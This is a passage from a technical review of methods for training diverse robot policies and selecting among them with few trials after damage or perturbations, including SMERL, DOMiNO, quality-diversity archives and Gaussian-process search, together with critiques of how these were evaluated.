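Even with the control, the separation is only approximate. Five-policy SAC is one network with an extra input $z$, and its reward does not discourage the network from ignoring $z$. Its five policies may therefore be nearly identical, as in the toy task, in which case choosing among them gains little. Five SAC runs from separate seeds would probably differ more and make a stricter control, but they would require five times as much training.

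The gap between five-policy SAC and SMERL also combines two effects of the bonus. The bonus can change the policies' average performance, and it can make the policies differ more from one another, which makes each trial more useful. Comparing the average performance of each set would separate them, but the curves show only the score after selection.

SAC+DIAYN gives the same bonus without the threshold. It did about as well as SMERL or worse in most comparisons, but better for the walker with failed motors and somewhat better for the walker with an obstacle. The threshold therefore seems to make results more consistent, though it doesn't give the best result in every test. DIAYN alone solved the tasks only occasionally.

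RARL (Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) trains a single policy while an adversary pushes the robot's torso and feet. Kumar and colleagues gave it five times as many training steps as the other methods because it learned more slowly. It handled forces and failed motors better than one-policy SAC, but handled obstacles worse. The comparison with SMERL is uneven because RARL gets no trials. It would be fairer to train five RARL policies from different seeds and give each one trial.

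### When the choice matters

For some of the perturbations, Kumar and colleagues also list the score of every SMERL policy. The table below summarises their results for the cheetah with a force on one joint. Policy 5 has the best score without any force, so an experimenter would keep it if no trials were possible.

| Force | Best policy | Its score | Policy 5 | Average of the five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
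| 0 | 5 | −72.3 | −72.3 | −91.2 |
| 100 | 5 | −83.8 | −83.8 | −92.2 |
| 300 | 1 | −222.7 | −424.1 | −528.1 |
| 500 | 3 | −283.7 | −669.5 | −709.3 |
| 700 | 3 | −769.7 | −913.9 | −1,088.1 |
| 900 | 2 | −1,238.3 | −1,282.5 | −1,291.9 |

A cheetah that never left the start would score −1,500. At force 300, picking policy 1 gains 305 points over a random choice. The experimenter could get 104 of those points without any trials by keeping policy 5, so the trials add the other 201. Policy 4 lowers the average at this force considerably, scoring −1,238.7 while the other four average −350.4.

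At force 900, choosing among the policies gains almost nothing. All five score between −1,238 and −1,425, little better than standing still, and even a perfect choice beats policy 5 by only 44 points. At force 100 the choice also matters little, because all five policies reach the goal. Trials are most valuable at forces in between, where some policies reach the goal and others don't.

These scores all come from one training seed, and Kumar and colleagues don't give the number of episodes behind each. Some look noisy. Policy 3, for example, scores −133.1 with no perturbation, but between −72 and −88 at every obstacle height and −87.5 at force 100. An unlucky run without perturbation is a more likely explanation than obstacles improving performance. If each score rests on only an episode or two, the best score in each row is probably too high, and so are the gains calculated from it. The main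 curves don't have this problem because they use fresh episodes.

The appendix has similar lists for all three robots, one for obstacles and one for forces, for a total of six lists with five perturbed settings each. The next table compares the best policy in each setting with the training favourite, the policy that scored highest without a perturbation.

| Robot and perturbation | Settings where the favourite is still best | Largest gain over the favourite |
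| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheetah, obstacle | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Cheetah, force | 1 of 5 | 386 (force 500) |
| Walker, obstacle | 2 of 5 | 113 (height 0.4) |
| Walker, force | 3 of 5 | 88 (force 90) |
| Hopper, obstacle | 2 of 5 | 117 (height 0.3) |
| Hopper, force | 3 of 5 | 444 (force 90) |

In 16 of the 30 settings, the policy that did best in training is still the best, so trials could not have found a better one. For the cheetah with an obstacle, policy 5 is best at every obstacle height. That may also be why five-policy SAC did not outperform one-policy SAC there, although the list covers only SMERL's policies.

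How much the trials seem to help depends on what the chosen policy is compared with. With a force of 50 on the walker, the best policy scores 787.6, which is 382 points above the average of 405.8, but it is also the training favourite, so an experimenter could have got the same score without trials. With a force of 90 on the hopper, the trials gain more over the favourite than over the average. The favourite drops to 191.0 while the other four policies score between 547 and 635, so the trials only need to rule out one bad policy, and a random pick from the five would also beat the favourite on average.

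None of the nine plots has a curve for the SMERL favourite used without trials. Such a curve would show how much of SMERL's lead over the single-policy methods depends on running trials in the new environment.

### Tuning on a test obstacle

SMERL has two settings that plain SAC lacks, the bonus weight $\alpha$ and the tolerance $\varepsilon$. To choose them, Kumar and colleagues trained cheetahs from a single seed with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 10 and $\varepsilon$ set to 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the SAC return. They compared how the cheetahs performed with an obstacle of height 0.2 in their path, then used the best-performing pair of values for every robot and every perturbation.

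An obstacle of that height is also one of the test environments, so the result for the cheetah with an obstacle is not independent of the tuning. The episodes spent on tuning also don't count towards the budget of five. The other eight comparisons are less affected by the tuning, because they involve a different robot or a different perturbation. SAC+DIAYN and RARL benefited similarly, since the same obstacle was used to choose SAC+DIAYN's bonus weight and RARL's optimiser settings.

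The tuning mattered because SMERL's robustness was sensitive to $\varepsilon$. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022), which combined SMERL's reward rule with a different diversity bonus, also reports that the rule is hard to tune.

### What the reviewers objected to

Four reviewers assessed the paper that Kumar and colleagues submitted to NeurIPS. The submitted objective used a sum over environments, while the published one uses a minimum. One reviewer pointed out that a set of policies can have a high sum by doing very well in most environments, even if it does very badly in the rest. The reviewer also noted that, without a limit on the size of the set, the best answer is the set of all policies.

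Another reviewer suspected that the test environments were designed to suit the method, and doubted that it would help when the new environment differs much from the old one. The reviewer therefore couldn't tell how much SMERL gains over training in varied environments or against an adversary. The reviewer also asked for the score of every policy in every test environment, to check that the same policy doesn't always win. The published lists largely meet that request, and they show that one policy does always win for the cheetah with an obstacle.

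One reviewer also asked how to choose $\varepsilon$ without validation environments; the paper uses the height-0.2 obstacle for this, but that obstacle comes from the test. Another objected that SMERL requires the optimal return, which means first solving the task by other means, and found the training conditions for RARL unclear. Two wanted the SAC+DIAYN results in the main text instead of the supplement. The meta-reviewer was favourable but asked Kumar and colleagues to explain more explicitly how their algorithm differs from SAC+DIAYN. None of the four reviewers questioned the use of three seeds, or the comparison of methods that had five trials with methods that had none.

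## Ten policies, ten trials each: DOMiNO and later diverse-policy experiments

SMERL's test gave each of five policies a single trial. DOMiNO (Diversity Optimization Maintaining Near Optimality), published by DeepMind researchers in 2022, gave each of ten policies ten trials, and its main results come from 20 training seeds, compared with SMERL's three. This reduces noise in both the choice of policy and the score, which makes the effect of selection easier to see.

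### Training ten different policies

As in SMERL, one neural network plays all the policies, but DOMiNO has no discriminator. It describes policy $i$ by a list of averages $\psi^i$, which in the walking tasks are the average positions and velocities of the joints, and trains each policy to keep its distance from its nearest neighbour:

$$\max\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\min_{j\neq i}\lVert\psi^i-\psi^j\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(\pi_i,E)\ge 0.9\,V^*.$$

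Here $E$ is the training environment and $V^*$ is the best value a policy can reach there. At every time step, a policy earns a diversity reward for moving its averages away from its nearest neighbour's. If a policy bends its left knee by 20 degrees on average and its neighbour averages 50, the policy earns more for keeping the knee straighter.

Policy 1 gets only the task reward, and its return serves as the estimate of $V^*$. For the other nine, training automatically adjusts the balance between the two rewards, giving the task reward more weight when a policy's return falls below 90 per cent of policy 1's and less when it is above. SMERL's bonus, by contrast, has a fixed weight and is either on or off.

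One task in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* only requires a simulated two-legged walker to stand. The ten policies include standing on both legs, standing on one leg with the other lifted forward or backward, spreading the legs, and stamping.

### The k-shot test

The researchers trained policies to stand and to walk, then changed the walker or its physics. Four types of perturbation came from an existing benchmark. The fifth, modelled on SMERL's motor failures, repeatedly disables two joints. At each perturbation strength, the researchers

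1. ran each of the ten policies for ten episodes, or 100 trials in total;
2. kept the policy that did best;
3. ran that policy for 40 fresh episodes and averaged its returns;
4. divided the average by the return of a baseline, a single policy that the same algorithm had trained on the task reward alone.

They repeated this for 20 training seeds and report the mean with a 95 per cent confidence interval that accounts for variation between both training seeds and evaluation episodes. DOMiNO did about as well as the baseline under small perturbations and achieved 1.5 to 2 times the baseline's return under large ones.

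A hundred trials were more than necessary. When the researchers varied the number, performance levelled off early, and about 30 trials were enough to beat the baseline. The normal model gives a similar result. With $t = s$, three trials for each of ten policies capture 87 per cent of the gain from a perfect choice, and ten trials each capture 95 per cent. The paper counts the budget in two ways. In the main test, $k = 10$ means ten trials per policy, or 100 in total, while in the test with varying budgets, $K = 30$ means 30 trials in total.

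The researchers also tested DOMiNO on BipedalWalker, a different simulated robot. They resized parts of its legs or put stumps, pits or stairs in its way. They ran every policy for 40 episodes in each perturbed setting, using the first ten to choose a policy and the other 30 for scoring. Diversity slowed the loss of performance as the legs changed shape, helped with stumps and pits, and did no harm with stairs. This design uses many episodes on policies that are not chosen, but those episodes also provide an unbiased score for every candidate. One could use the same data to calculate the average over the set or the score of a policy fixed in advance.

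### Ten policies without a diversity reward

The baseline had no trials and DOMiNO had 100, so the ratio between them can't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of selection. The researchers added a "no diversity" control, with ten policies trained only on the task reward and selected the same way. The chosen policy did about as well as the single-policy baseline, and they conclude that training had found the same policy ten times.

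On these tasks, running trials added almost nothing when the policies weren't diverse, and the gap between DOMiNO and the control measures what diversity adds when trials are available. Someone who couldn't run trials would probably use policy 1, which trained on the task reward alone and so should perform much like the baseline. The comparison doesn't include policy 1 without trials, but if it matches the baseline, the entire gain of 1.5 to 2 times from diversity depends on being able to try the policies out.

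The result for DOMiNO's control differs from SMERL's, where five SAC policies trained without a diversity bonus outperformed a single one in eight of nine comparisons. The two experiments used different learning algorithms and simulated tasks, and SMERL used only three seeds, so some of its gaps may be noise. DOMiNO's control used many more seeds, but its result comes from one robot and two tasks.

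Training policies in separate runs, rather than ten in one network, may produce little variety. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained 32 policies independently on each of four simulated robots, as a control for their own method. They recorded how much of the time each foot touched the ground and used this to calculate the Vendi Score, which is roughly the number of distinct behaviours in a set. The sets scored between 1.04 and 1.28, so by this measure the 32 policies for each robot showed little more than one behaviour.

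But the measure is coarse. Two policies that differ by 20 percentage points in the contact time of one foot count as only 1.3 behaviours. It also leaves out how high the feet rise, which matters when there is an obstacle. Policies trained from separate seeds could therefore still differ under a perturbation.

### Settings chosen without the perturbed tasks

For their main results, the DOMiNO researchers tuned each method on the original task, choosing the settings that gave the most diverse high-scoring policies. Unlike Kumar and colleagues, they did not use the perturbed test environments for tuning.

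This rule put SMERL at a disadvantage. The researchers ran SMERL's reward rule with DOMiNO's diversity reward, and tuning selected a diversity weight of 0.5. When they later tried weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 on the perturbed tasks, a weight of 1 worked best and roughly tied with DOMiNO. This comparison slightly favors SMERL, because only the test results showed that 1 was the best weight.

With its weight set to 0.5, SMERL produced a diverse set of ten policies but no diversity at any other set size the researchers tried. DOMiNO has no such weight to set, so its advantage over SMERL seems to be that it is easier to tune.

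### When a ratio misleads

Dividing by the baseline's return makes different perturbations easier to compare, but it hides how well either policy performs. Here are four invented results for a task with a maximum return of 1,000:

| Baseline | Selected policy | Ratio | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | 900 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 600 | 900 | 1.5 | 300 |
| 200 | 400 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 10 |

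The second row is the only one where selection turns failure into success, but it doesn't have the highest ratio. In the last row, both policies have failed, and a difference of 10 may be noise. The researchers warn that the ratio can mislead when all methods perform about equally, and they also publish the raw returns. Every method's return falls as the perturbations grow, but DOMiNO's falls more slowly.

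Ratios also depend on the zero point of the reward scale. If every episode in the last row earned an extra 500 points, the ratio would drop from 2.0 to 1.02, though neither policy had changed. With negative returns, the ratio can make an improvement look like a loss. At a force of 500, SMERL's cheetah returned −283.7 with the best policy and −669.5 with the training favourite, a ratio of 0.42.

Averaging ratios over seeds adds a bias. Suppose two equally good methods each return 400 or 800 with equal probability, depending on the seed. The four possible pairs have ratios of 1, 2, 0.5 and 1, which average 1.125, so whichever method is in the numerator appears 12.5 per cent better. Dividing one average return by the other gives the correct ratio of 1. Comparing DOMiNO with the "no diversity" control largely avoids this problem, because both scores have the same denominator.

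### From ten policies to thousands

Quality-diversity algorithms train far larger sets of policies. They divide the possible behaviours into cells, for example by how often each foot touches the ground, and keep the best policy found for each cell in an archive. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) describes an algorithm that derives its own measures of behaviour from each policy's states and actions, and can find thousands of policies.

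They tested the methods on BipedalWalker by changing the friction of the ground or the mass of the robot. For each method, they plotted the return of its best policy against the size of the change and calculated the area under the curve. AutoQD had the largest area for friction, at 1,430, compared with 1,309 for the runner-up and 496 for SMERL. For mass, the areas were 296, 272 and 71. The areas are reported without a margin of error, and the error bands on the curves reflect 32 evaluation runs, so they don't show how much another training run would change the result.

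If the winner is not re-tested on fresh episodes, the winner's curse also inflates its score more in larger sets. Among 1,000 equally good policies, the highest average over 32 runs overstates the winner's value by 0.57 standard deviations of a single return, compared with 0.21 among five.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also count how many policies still succeed after the environment changes. They count a policy as successful if its average return is at least 90 per cent of the best return that any method achieved in the original environment. AutoQD had more successful policies than the other methods across the friction settings. When the threshold was 70 per cent, the LSTM-Aurora method also had many successful policies under moderate changes in friction, but AutoQD and a third method had more under large changes.

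The number of successful policies is informative because a single best score can come from one exceptional policy. But the fraction that succeed matters more to someone with only a few trials. An archive of 1,000 policies with 50 successes has ten times as many successes as a set of ten policies with five, but someone trying policies in random order would need about 20 attempts on average to find the first success in the archive and about two in the small set.

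"Few-shot" adaptation can also take many trials when the archive is large. Wan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity*, train archives from a handful of demonstrations and add a reward for episodes that land in an empty cell. They test "few-shot adaptation" to hurdles, a failing knee motor and changed friction, with five unseen settings for each. They write in the main text that they evaluate the top-performing policies, but in the appendix that they evaluate all of them and select the best. Evaluating all of them can mean testing 2,500 policies in every setting for an archive with a 50-by-50 grid.

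The extra reward improved adaptation or left it about the same. Wan and colleagues don't report testing the winning policy again in fresh episodes, so the scores probably overstate its performance. The extra reward also fills more archive cells, which gives the search more good policies to find but also more chances of a lucky score. The experiment covers two archives per method, too few to tell how much the result varies between training runs. With two values, a conventional 95 per cent interval extends nine standard deviations either side of the mean.

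### Repulsive populations and the cost of diversity

RePPO, a 2026 method from Hedayatian and colleagues, returns to smaller sets. It trains 32 policies together and rewards each one for moving its pattern of foot contacts away from those of similar policies, more strongly when both policies score well. The main experiments run every policy in the environment where it trained, so they don't test adaptation. Adapting to changing conditions appears in the conclusion only as a possible use.

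The results do show how much diversity lowers performance before any perturbation. The independently trained policies are the control described above. The averages exclude policies that scored below 10 per cent of the best return found on the task, or 25 per cent for Ant.

| Robot | Average, independent | Average, RePPO | Best, independent | Best, RePPO | Vendi Score, independent | Vendi Score, RePPO |
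| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 3,683 | 3,011 | 4,339 | 4,090 | 1.10 | 1.82 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,125 | 4,419 | 10,185 | 9,536 | 1.04 | 6.02 |
| Humanoid | 6,744 | 6,130 | 8,601 | 8,190 | 1.28 | 6.38 |
| Walker2D | 6,191 | 4,035 | 7,624 | 7,764 | 1.15 | 4.59 |

On HalfCheetah, diversity cuts the average return by half but the best return by only 6 per cent, so a user who picked a policy at random would lose much more than one who could identify the best. On Humanoid, the average falls by only 9 per cent, even though the set has about five times as many distinct behaviours. No one has tested whether those behaviours would help under a perturbation.

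Diversity can also improve the best policy in the original environment. In the video game Seaquest, all the policies trained independently stayed near the sea floor. RePPO pushed some policies into shallower water, and in four of five training runs its best policy played just below the surface and outscored every independently trained policy.

### Policies that were lucky once

In large archives, the winner's curse can begin during training. A standard quality-diversity algorithm runs each new policy once and stores it if it scores higher than the policy already in its cell. In every cell, a policy with a lucky score stays until a better or even luckier one comes along. Suppose 100 policies compete for one cell, each with a true value of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 between runs. The stored score will be about 751 on average, but the stored policy's true value is still 500.

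Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extract-QD Framework* that luck can also put a policy in the wrong cell. A faulty sensor reading may put a policy that walks on four legs in the cell for walking on three. Because it is faster than any policy that really walks on three legs, it takes the place of one that does. If the robot later loses the use of a leg, the policy stored for that case won't work.

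Their algorithm, Extract-ME, uses a quarter of its runs to retest policies already in the archive. In a round of 128 runs, 96 go to new policies and 32 to stored ones. The algorithm removes each of these 32 from the archive, combines the new result with its earlier ones, and makes it compete for a place again, possibly in a different cell. In the example, a second run of the winner would return 500 on average and lower its score from 751 to about 625, so a rival could overtake it.

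Each cell keeps up to eight candidates, so there is usually a replacement when a policy drops in rank or moves to another cell. Higher-ranked candidates are more likely to be tested again, and only the top one in each cell enters the final archive. Running every new policy several times would also reduce the effect of luck, but it would require many more trials. On standard noisy tasks, Flageat and colleagues found that Extract-ME did at least as well as the best existing method for each task.

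Repeated testing reduces the bias in the stored scores but doesn't remove it. Trials in a new environment can reveal that a policy's stored score was lucky. But if the archive is too large to try in full and the experimenter uses stored scores to choose which policies to try, some of the trials will go to policies with lucky scores.

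## More policies than trials: using similarity between policies

A Gaussian process uses the result of one policy's trial to update the estimates for similar policies, so a search can cover far more policies than it has trials.

### How one trial changes three estimates

A Gaussian process models the unknown values of all the policies as jointly normal. Each policy has a predicted value and a standard deviation, and each pair of policies has a correlation. A formula called the kernel calculates this correlation from the distance between the two policies, so close policies are highly correlated and distant ones have almost no correlation.

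Suppose policy A runs once and returns $R$. If $\mu_A$ was the prediction for A before the trial, the prediction for any policy B changes by

$$\frac{\rho\,t^2}{t^2+s^2}\,(R-\mu_A),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between A and B, $t$ is the standard deviation of the policy values and $s$ is the noise in one episode. The variance of B's prediction falls from $t^2$ to $t^2\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}\right)$. Setting $\rho = 1$ gives the update for A itself.

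Take three policies with $t = 100$ and $s = 50$. A and B are similar, and C is unlike either. A has the highest prediction, so it runs first, and it returns only 400.

| Policy | Correlation with A | Prediction before | Prediction after | Standard deviation after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 600 | 440 | 45 |
| B | 0.8 | 580 | 452 | 70 |
| C | 0.1 | 540 | 524 | 100 |

If the model ignored similarity, B would be tried next, with a prediction of 580. But A's failure in a single episode also lowers B's prediction by 128 points, so the next trial goes to C.

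This works only because some pairs of policies are more similar than others. If every pair had the same correlation, A's failure would lower the estimates for B and C equally, and B would still be tried next.

### A damaged robot with 13,000 gaits

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, later published in *Nature*), Cully, Clune and colleagues used a Gaussian process to help a six-legged robot walk after damage. They call their method Intelligent Trial and Error. The robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers define each gait.

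Before any damage, a quality-diversity algorithm tested 40 million gaits on a simulated, intact robot. It sorted them by the share of time that each leg touches the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. Six legs with five levels each give 15,625 combinations, or cells, and the algorithm found gaits for about 13,000 of them. The computation took two weeks. Allard, Smith and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* that the same tests would have taken a real robot 6.3 years of walking.

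The simulated speeds serve as the predictions before the first trial. The Gaussian process then models the difference between simulation and reality:

$$\text{predicted speed} = \text{simulated speed} + \text{correction learned from trials}.$$

If a gait runs 0.2 m/s slower than in simulation, the predicted speeds of gaits with similar leg contacts fall too, while those of very different gaits stay at their simulated values. Cully and colleagues set the kernel so that one trial noticeably changes the predictions for about 10 per cent of the map, or some 1,300 gaits. A wider kernel needed fewer trials but risked ruling out good gaits along with bad ones.

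A UCB rule chooses the next gait by adding 0.05 standard deviations to each gait's predicted speed and taking the highest total. The multiple is small because most of the exploration has already happened in simulation. Each trial lasts five seconds, or about eight with preparation and measurement.

The search stops once a measured speed reaches 90 per cent of the highest speed still predicted for any gait. As failures lower the predictions, this target falls. For example, a gait measured at 0.24 m/s would not end the search while the highest prediction was 0.40 m/s, but it would once that prediction had dropped to 0.26 m/s. The search also stops after 20 trials, a limit the robot reached in only 2 of 240 runs.

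Those 240 runs cover six conditions, with five runs for each of eight separately generated maps in each condition. Cully and colleagues compared the result with a standard hand-designed gait that moves the legs in two groups of three. The speeds after the search are medians, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait after search (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
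| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 (0.26–0.36) |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 (0.18–0.31) |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 (0.18–0.26) |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 (0.17–0.26) |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 (0.12–0.24) |
| Makeshift leg repair | 0.12 | 0.30 (0.21–0.33) |

The undamaged robot needed a median of three trials and 24 seconds to find a working gait. Across the four kinds of leg damage, the median was eight trials and 66 seconds, and 90 per cent of runs took between 3 and 16 trials. The robot tried fewer than one in a thousand of its candidate gaits before it found one that worked.

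These speeds may be slightly too high. The search stops when a measurement is high enough, so a lucky measurement is more likely to end it, and Cully and colleagues don't describe running the chosen gait again. The bias is probably small, because they put the measurement noise at roughly 10 per cent of the speed, while damage slows the hand-designed gait by about 80 per cent.

### How much the search adds to the map

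The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline for judging the search because many gaits in the map might cope with damage. Cully and colleagues tested this possibility in simulation by removing each leg in turn and replacing parts of their method. The table gives median speeds in m/s.

| Method | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random gaits from the map, keeping the best | 0.21 | 0.26 |
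| Gaussian-process search of the map, without simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian-process search without the map | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Most of the recovery comes from having the map. Trying 17 random gaits from it and keeping the fastest would reach 0.21 m/s, and the full search adds 0.05 m/s. Without the simulated speeds as a starting point, the Gaussian process did no better than random picks. Seventeen trials are too few to learn from scratch how speed varies across a six-dimensional space, so similarity helped only when combined with a good prior.

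The search also can't find a gait the map lacks. In a second experiment, a robot arm with eight joints had to drop a ball into a bin after each of 14 kinds of damage. It succeeded in every run for 12 of them, but in only 60 and 80 per cent of runs for the other two, where the positions that would have worked lay outside the map. Allard and colleagues point out that later methods of this type also assume some stored behaviours still work after damage. Storing more behaviours makes this more likely but makes choosing among them harder.

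A third difficulty is that short trials may not predict how a gait performs later. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) gave a simulated six-legged robot up to ten trials to choose among 24 gaits. Each trial lasted at most 1.5 seconds, and the robot was not put back on its feet between trials. The chosen gait then ran for three seconds, which were scored separately. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines speed, straightness, energy use and stability.

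Kim's own method predicts how each gait will hold up over a longer run. Its final score was 0.106 higher than a Gaussian-process search modelled on Cully and colleagues' method, and 0.086 higher than a robot that kept its default gait. The Gaussian-process search therefore scored 0.020 lower than the default gait, and it produced very poor walking 10 percentage points more often. The 0.020 gap may be noise, and Kim says the search is not a reproduction of the original method. The search also had no data from damaged robots, whereas Kim's method had learned from simulated damage to other legs. Still, with ten trials, the search did not reliably improve on the default gait when each trial was brief and left the robot in a different position.

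### Combining logged data with trials

The damaged robot's first predictions came from a simulator. In *Active Offline Policy Selection*, Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) used recorded data instead. Their candidates come from offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies on a fixed log of past behaviour without running them. Off-policy evaluation can then use the same log to roughly estimate each policy's value, but these estimates become unreliable when a policy acts very differently from whatever produced the log.

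Their model has three parts. The values $\mu_k$ of the $K$ policies follow a Gaussian process. Each policy has one logged-data estimate $\rho_k$, and each trial of it gives a return $r_k$:

$$\rho_k \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \sigma_\rho^2), \qquad r_k \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \sigma_r^2).$$

The model thus treats a logged-data estimate as another noisy measurement of the same value. If the estimate is 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and a single episode has a standard deviation of 20, the estimate counts as much as four episodes. If the policy runs twice and returns 20 and 40, the combined measurement is $(4 \times 50 + 20 + 40)/6 \approx 43$. The Gaussian process adjusts this figure towards the measurements of similar policies.

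To measure similarity, Konyushkova and colleagues take 1,000 random states from the log and compute the action that each policy would choose in every one. The distance $\bar d$ between two policies is the average difference between their actions. For continuous actions, such as joint speeds, this is ordinary geometric distance. For video games, it is the share of states in which the two policies press different buttons. The covariance between their values is

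$$\sigma_k^2\,\exp(-\bar d/\ell),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the policy values and $\ell$ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. None of this requires running a policy or knowing how someone trained it.

The next trial goes to the policy with the highest predicted value plus five standard deviations. Results hardly changed when the number of standard deviations was between one and seven. When the budget runs out, the method recommends the policy with the highest predicted value, which need not be the one with the highest average return. If a policy was lucky in its trials but similar policies did badly, its predicted value is lower than its average return.

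### Regret with up to 256 candidates

Konyushkova and colleagues tested the method on sixteen tasks in three domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Policies per task | Policies drawn per experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated movement and manipulation (DeepMind Control Suite) | 9 | up to 96 | 50 |
| Simulated robot arm with camera images | 4 | up to 256 | 200 |
| Atari games | 3 | 210 | 200 |

They repeated each experiment 100 times with different draws and plotted selection regret, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, against the number of episodes. One comparison method picks the policy with the highest estimate from logged data and runs no trials, so its regret is a flat line. The other spreads the trials evenly across the policies and treats them as unrelated.

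Dividing trials evenly among the policies did worse than the logged-data estimates in all three domains at every budget tested, partly because individual episodes were so noisy. In all four robot-arm tasks, one policy's returns varied between episodes about as much as the policies' values differed from one another, or more. After a few episodes, the combined method had lower regret than either alternative. On the robot arm, it was slightly unreliable at first, but before 100 episodes, or half an episode per candidate, its regret was less than half that of the logged-data estimates.

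Results for some tasks differ from the averages. In two of the robot-arm tasks, choosing by the logged-data estimates alone already gave a nearly perfect policy, so trials could barely improve the choice.

Konyushkova and colleagues also removed each part of the method:

- **Logged-data estimates.** Removing them always increased regret considerably. On the robot arm, 100 trials guided by similarity alone were still not as good as the estimates with no trials.
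- **Similarity.** Using it reduced regret in 11 of 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other.
- **Choice of the next trial.** A UCB rule generally did better than even trials. Without similarity or logged-data estimates, however, its regret stayed high until it had run each of the 200 policies once.

Similarity between policies also changes how much the number of candidates matters. With 25 robot-arm policies and 100 episodes, spreading trials evenly across the policies worked almost as well as the full method. With 200 policies, an even spread did much worse, while the full method was almost unaffected. The larger set was about as diverse as the smaller one, so it contained more near-copies but few new kinds of behaviour.

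The researchers tried eight ways of calculating the estimates, with 50 trials each. The trials improved on the initial choice in every case, but some estimates were so poor that ignoring them would have given lower regret.

The method also rarely tried bad policies, which matters on hardware. The worst tenth of the policies received 0.2 to 1.4 per cent of the trials, compared with 10 to 12 per cent when trials were divided evenly.

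### The real-robot test

On a real robot arm that stacks objects, the researchers drew 20 policies at a time from a set of 36. Each evaluation of a policy was five stacking attempts, one for each group of objects. The logged-data estimates were already very good, correlating at 0.84 with the true returns. The combined method achieved lower regret than these estimates within 200 evaluations, though its results varied a lot.

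That budget of 200 evaluations is large, since it allows ten evaluations for each of the 20 candidates and up to 1,000 stacking attempts in total. The test shows that the method works on hardware, but not that it can choose well with fewer trials than policies.

A second test on the same robot comes closer to that. The researchers took 69 snapshots from the training of the best policy and, before running any of them, predicted their values from their similarity to the 36 policies already evaluated. They then ran only the five most promising snapshots. All five scored higher than the existing best policy, by between 1.6 and 5.0 per cent. These gains are small and have no reported margin of error, and the largest may be overstated because it is the highest of five noisy scores.

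### When similar actions give different returns

The method relies on the assumption that policies with similar actions earn similar returns. The ablations support this assumption on those sixteen tasks, but the candidates ran in the environment that produced the log. A perturbation can break the assumption in several ways.

In the simplest case, a threshold separates two policies that act alike. Two runners might lift their feet 9 and 11 centimetres and otherwise move the same way. A 10-centimetre obstacle would trip the first but not the second, even though their actions are as similar as before. If these were policies A and B in the three-policy example, A's fall would lower the prediction for B from 580 to 452, and the search would pass over B even though B clears the obstacle.

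A perturbation can also put the robot in states that the log doesn't contain. Two policies may choose the same actions everywhere on flat ground but react differently after a stumble. Their measured distance would be zero, because the log contains no stumbles.

In unstable systems, small differences can grow even without a perturbation. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) studied policies that learn by imitating an expert. Their reward swung sharply from one training step to the next, while their imitation error (how far their actions are from the expert's) changed smoothly. Good and bad policies lay very close together. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) gives a mathematical reason. In chaotic systems, return as a function of a policy's parameters can be a fractal, with abrupt changes at every scale, even if nothing in the environment is random.

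So similarity helps only if the distance captures what the perturbation affects. Cully and colleagues' measure suited leg damage well. After the robot lost a leg, the gaits that still worked well were mostly those that had barely used that leg, so they were close together in the map. The exact choice of measure mattered less than one might expect, since the results were similar when the researchers picked six measures at random from a list of 63. Similarity is probably also safe to use for gradual changes, such as a gentle slope, since maps made on flat ground still led to fast gaits on simulated slopes of up to 10 degrees.

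With few trials, it is hard to tell that the model's assumption has failed. Konyushkova and colleagues first fit $\ell$ to the logged-data estimates, which describe the old environment, and then refit it after every episode, but a handful of returns will hardly change it. An experimenter could check the assumption directly by running two policies that the kernel treats as almost identical. If their returns differ by much more than repeated runs of one policy do, similarity predicts returns poorly in the new environment.

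### Spending trials on further training

So far the policies have stayed fixed during the trials. An experimenter could instead use some of the budget to train them further (fine-tuning). In *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide one budget between trials and fine-tuning. They count the budget in time steps, not episodes.

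The experiments use 16 datasets from four simulated walking robots, with 16 policies trained offline on each dataset. Each round fine-tunes one policy for 10,000 steps and tests it for another 10,000. A statistical model fitted to that policy's past scores then simulates 100 possible sequences of future scores. The policy's index is the highest 95th percentile of these simulated scores over the remaining rounds, and the policy with the highest index gets the next round. A budget of 160,000 steps allows eight rounds, so at least half the policies never run.

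Regret has a different meaning here. It is the gap between the final policy and the best policy any candidate could have become with the whole budget. In the table, 0 corresponds to that best policy and 100 to a policy that acts at random.

| Strategy | Regret, 160,000 steps | Regret, 320,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest logged-data estimate, no trials | 69.0 | 70.6 |
| Fine-tune that policy with the whole budget | 63.3 | 45.0 |
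| Test all policies equally, no fine-tuning | 21.5 | 24.9 |
| Best initial policy, if known in advance | 21.0 | 24.7 |
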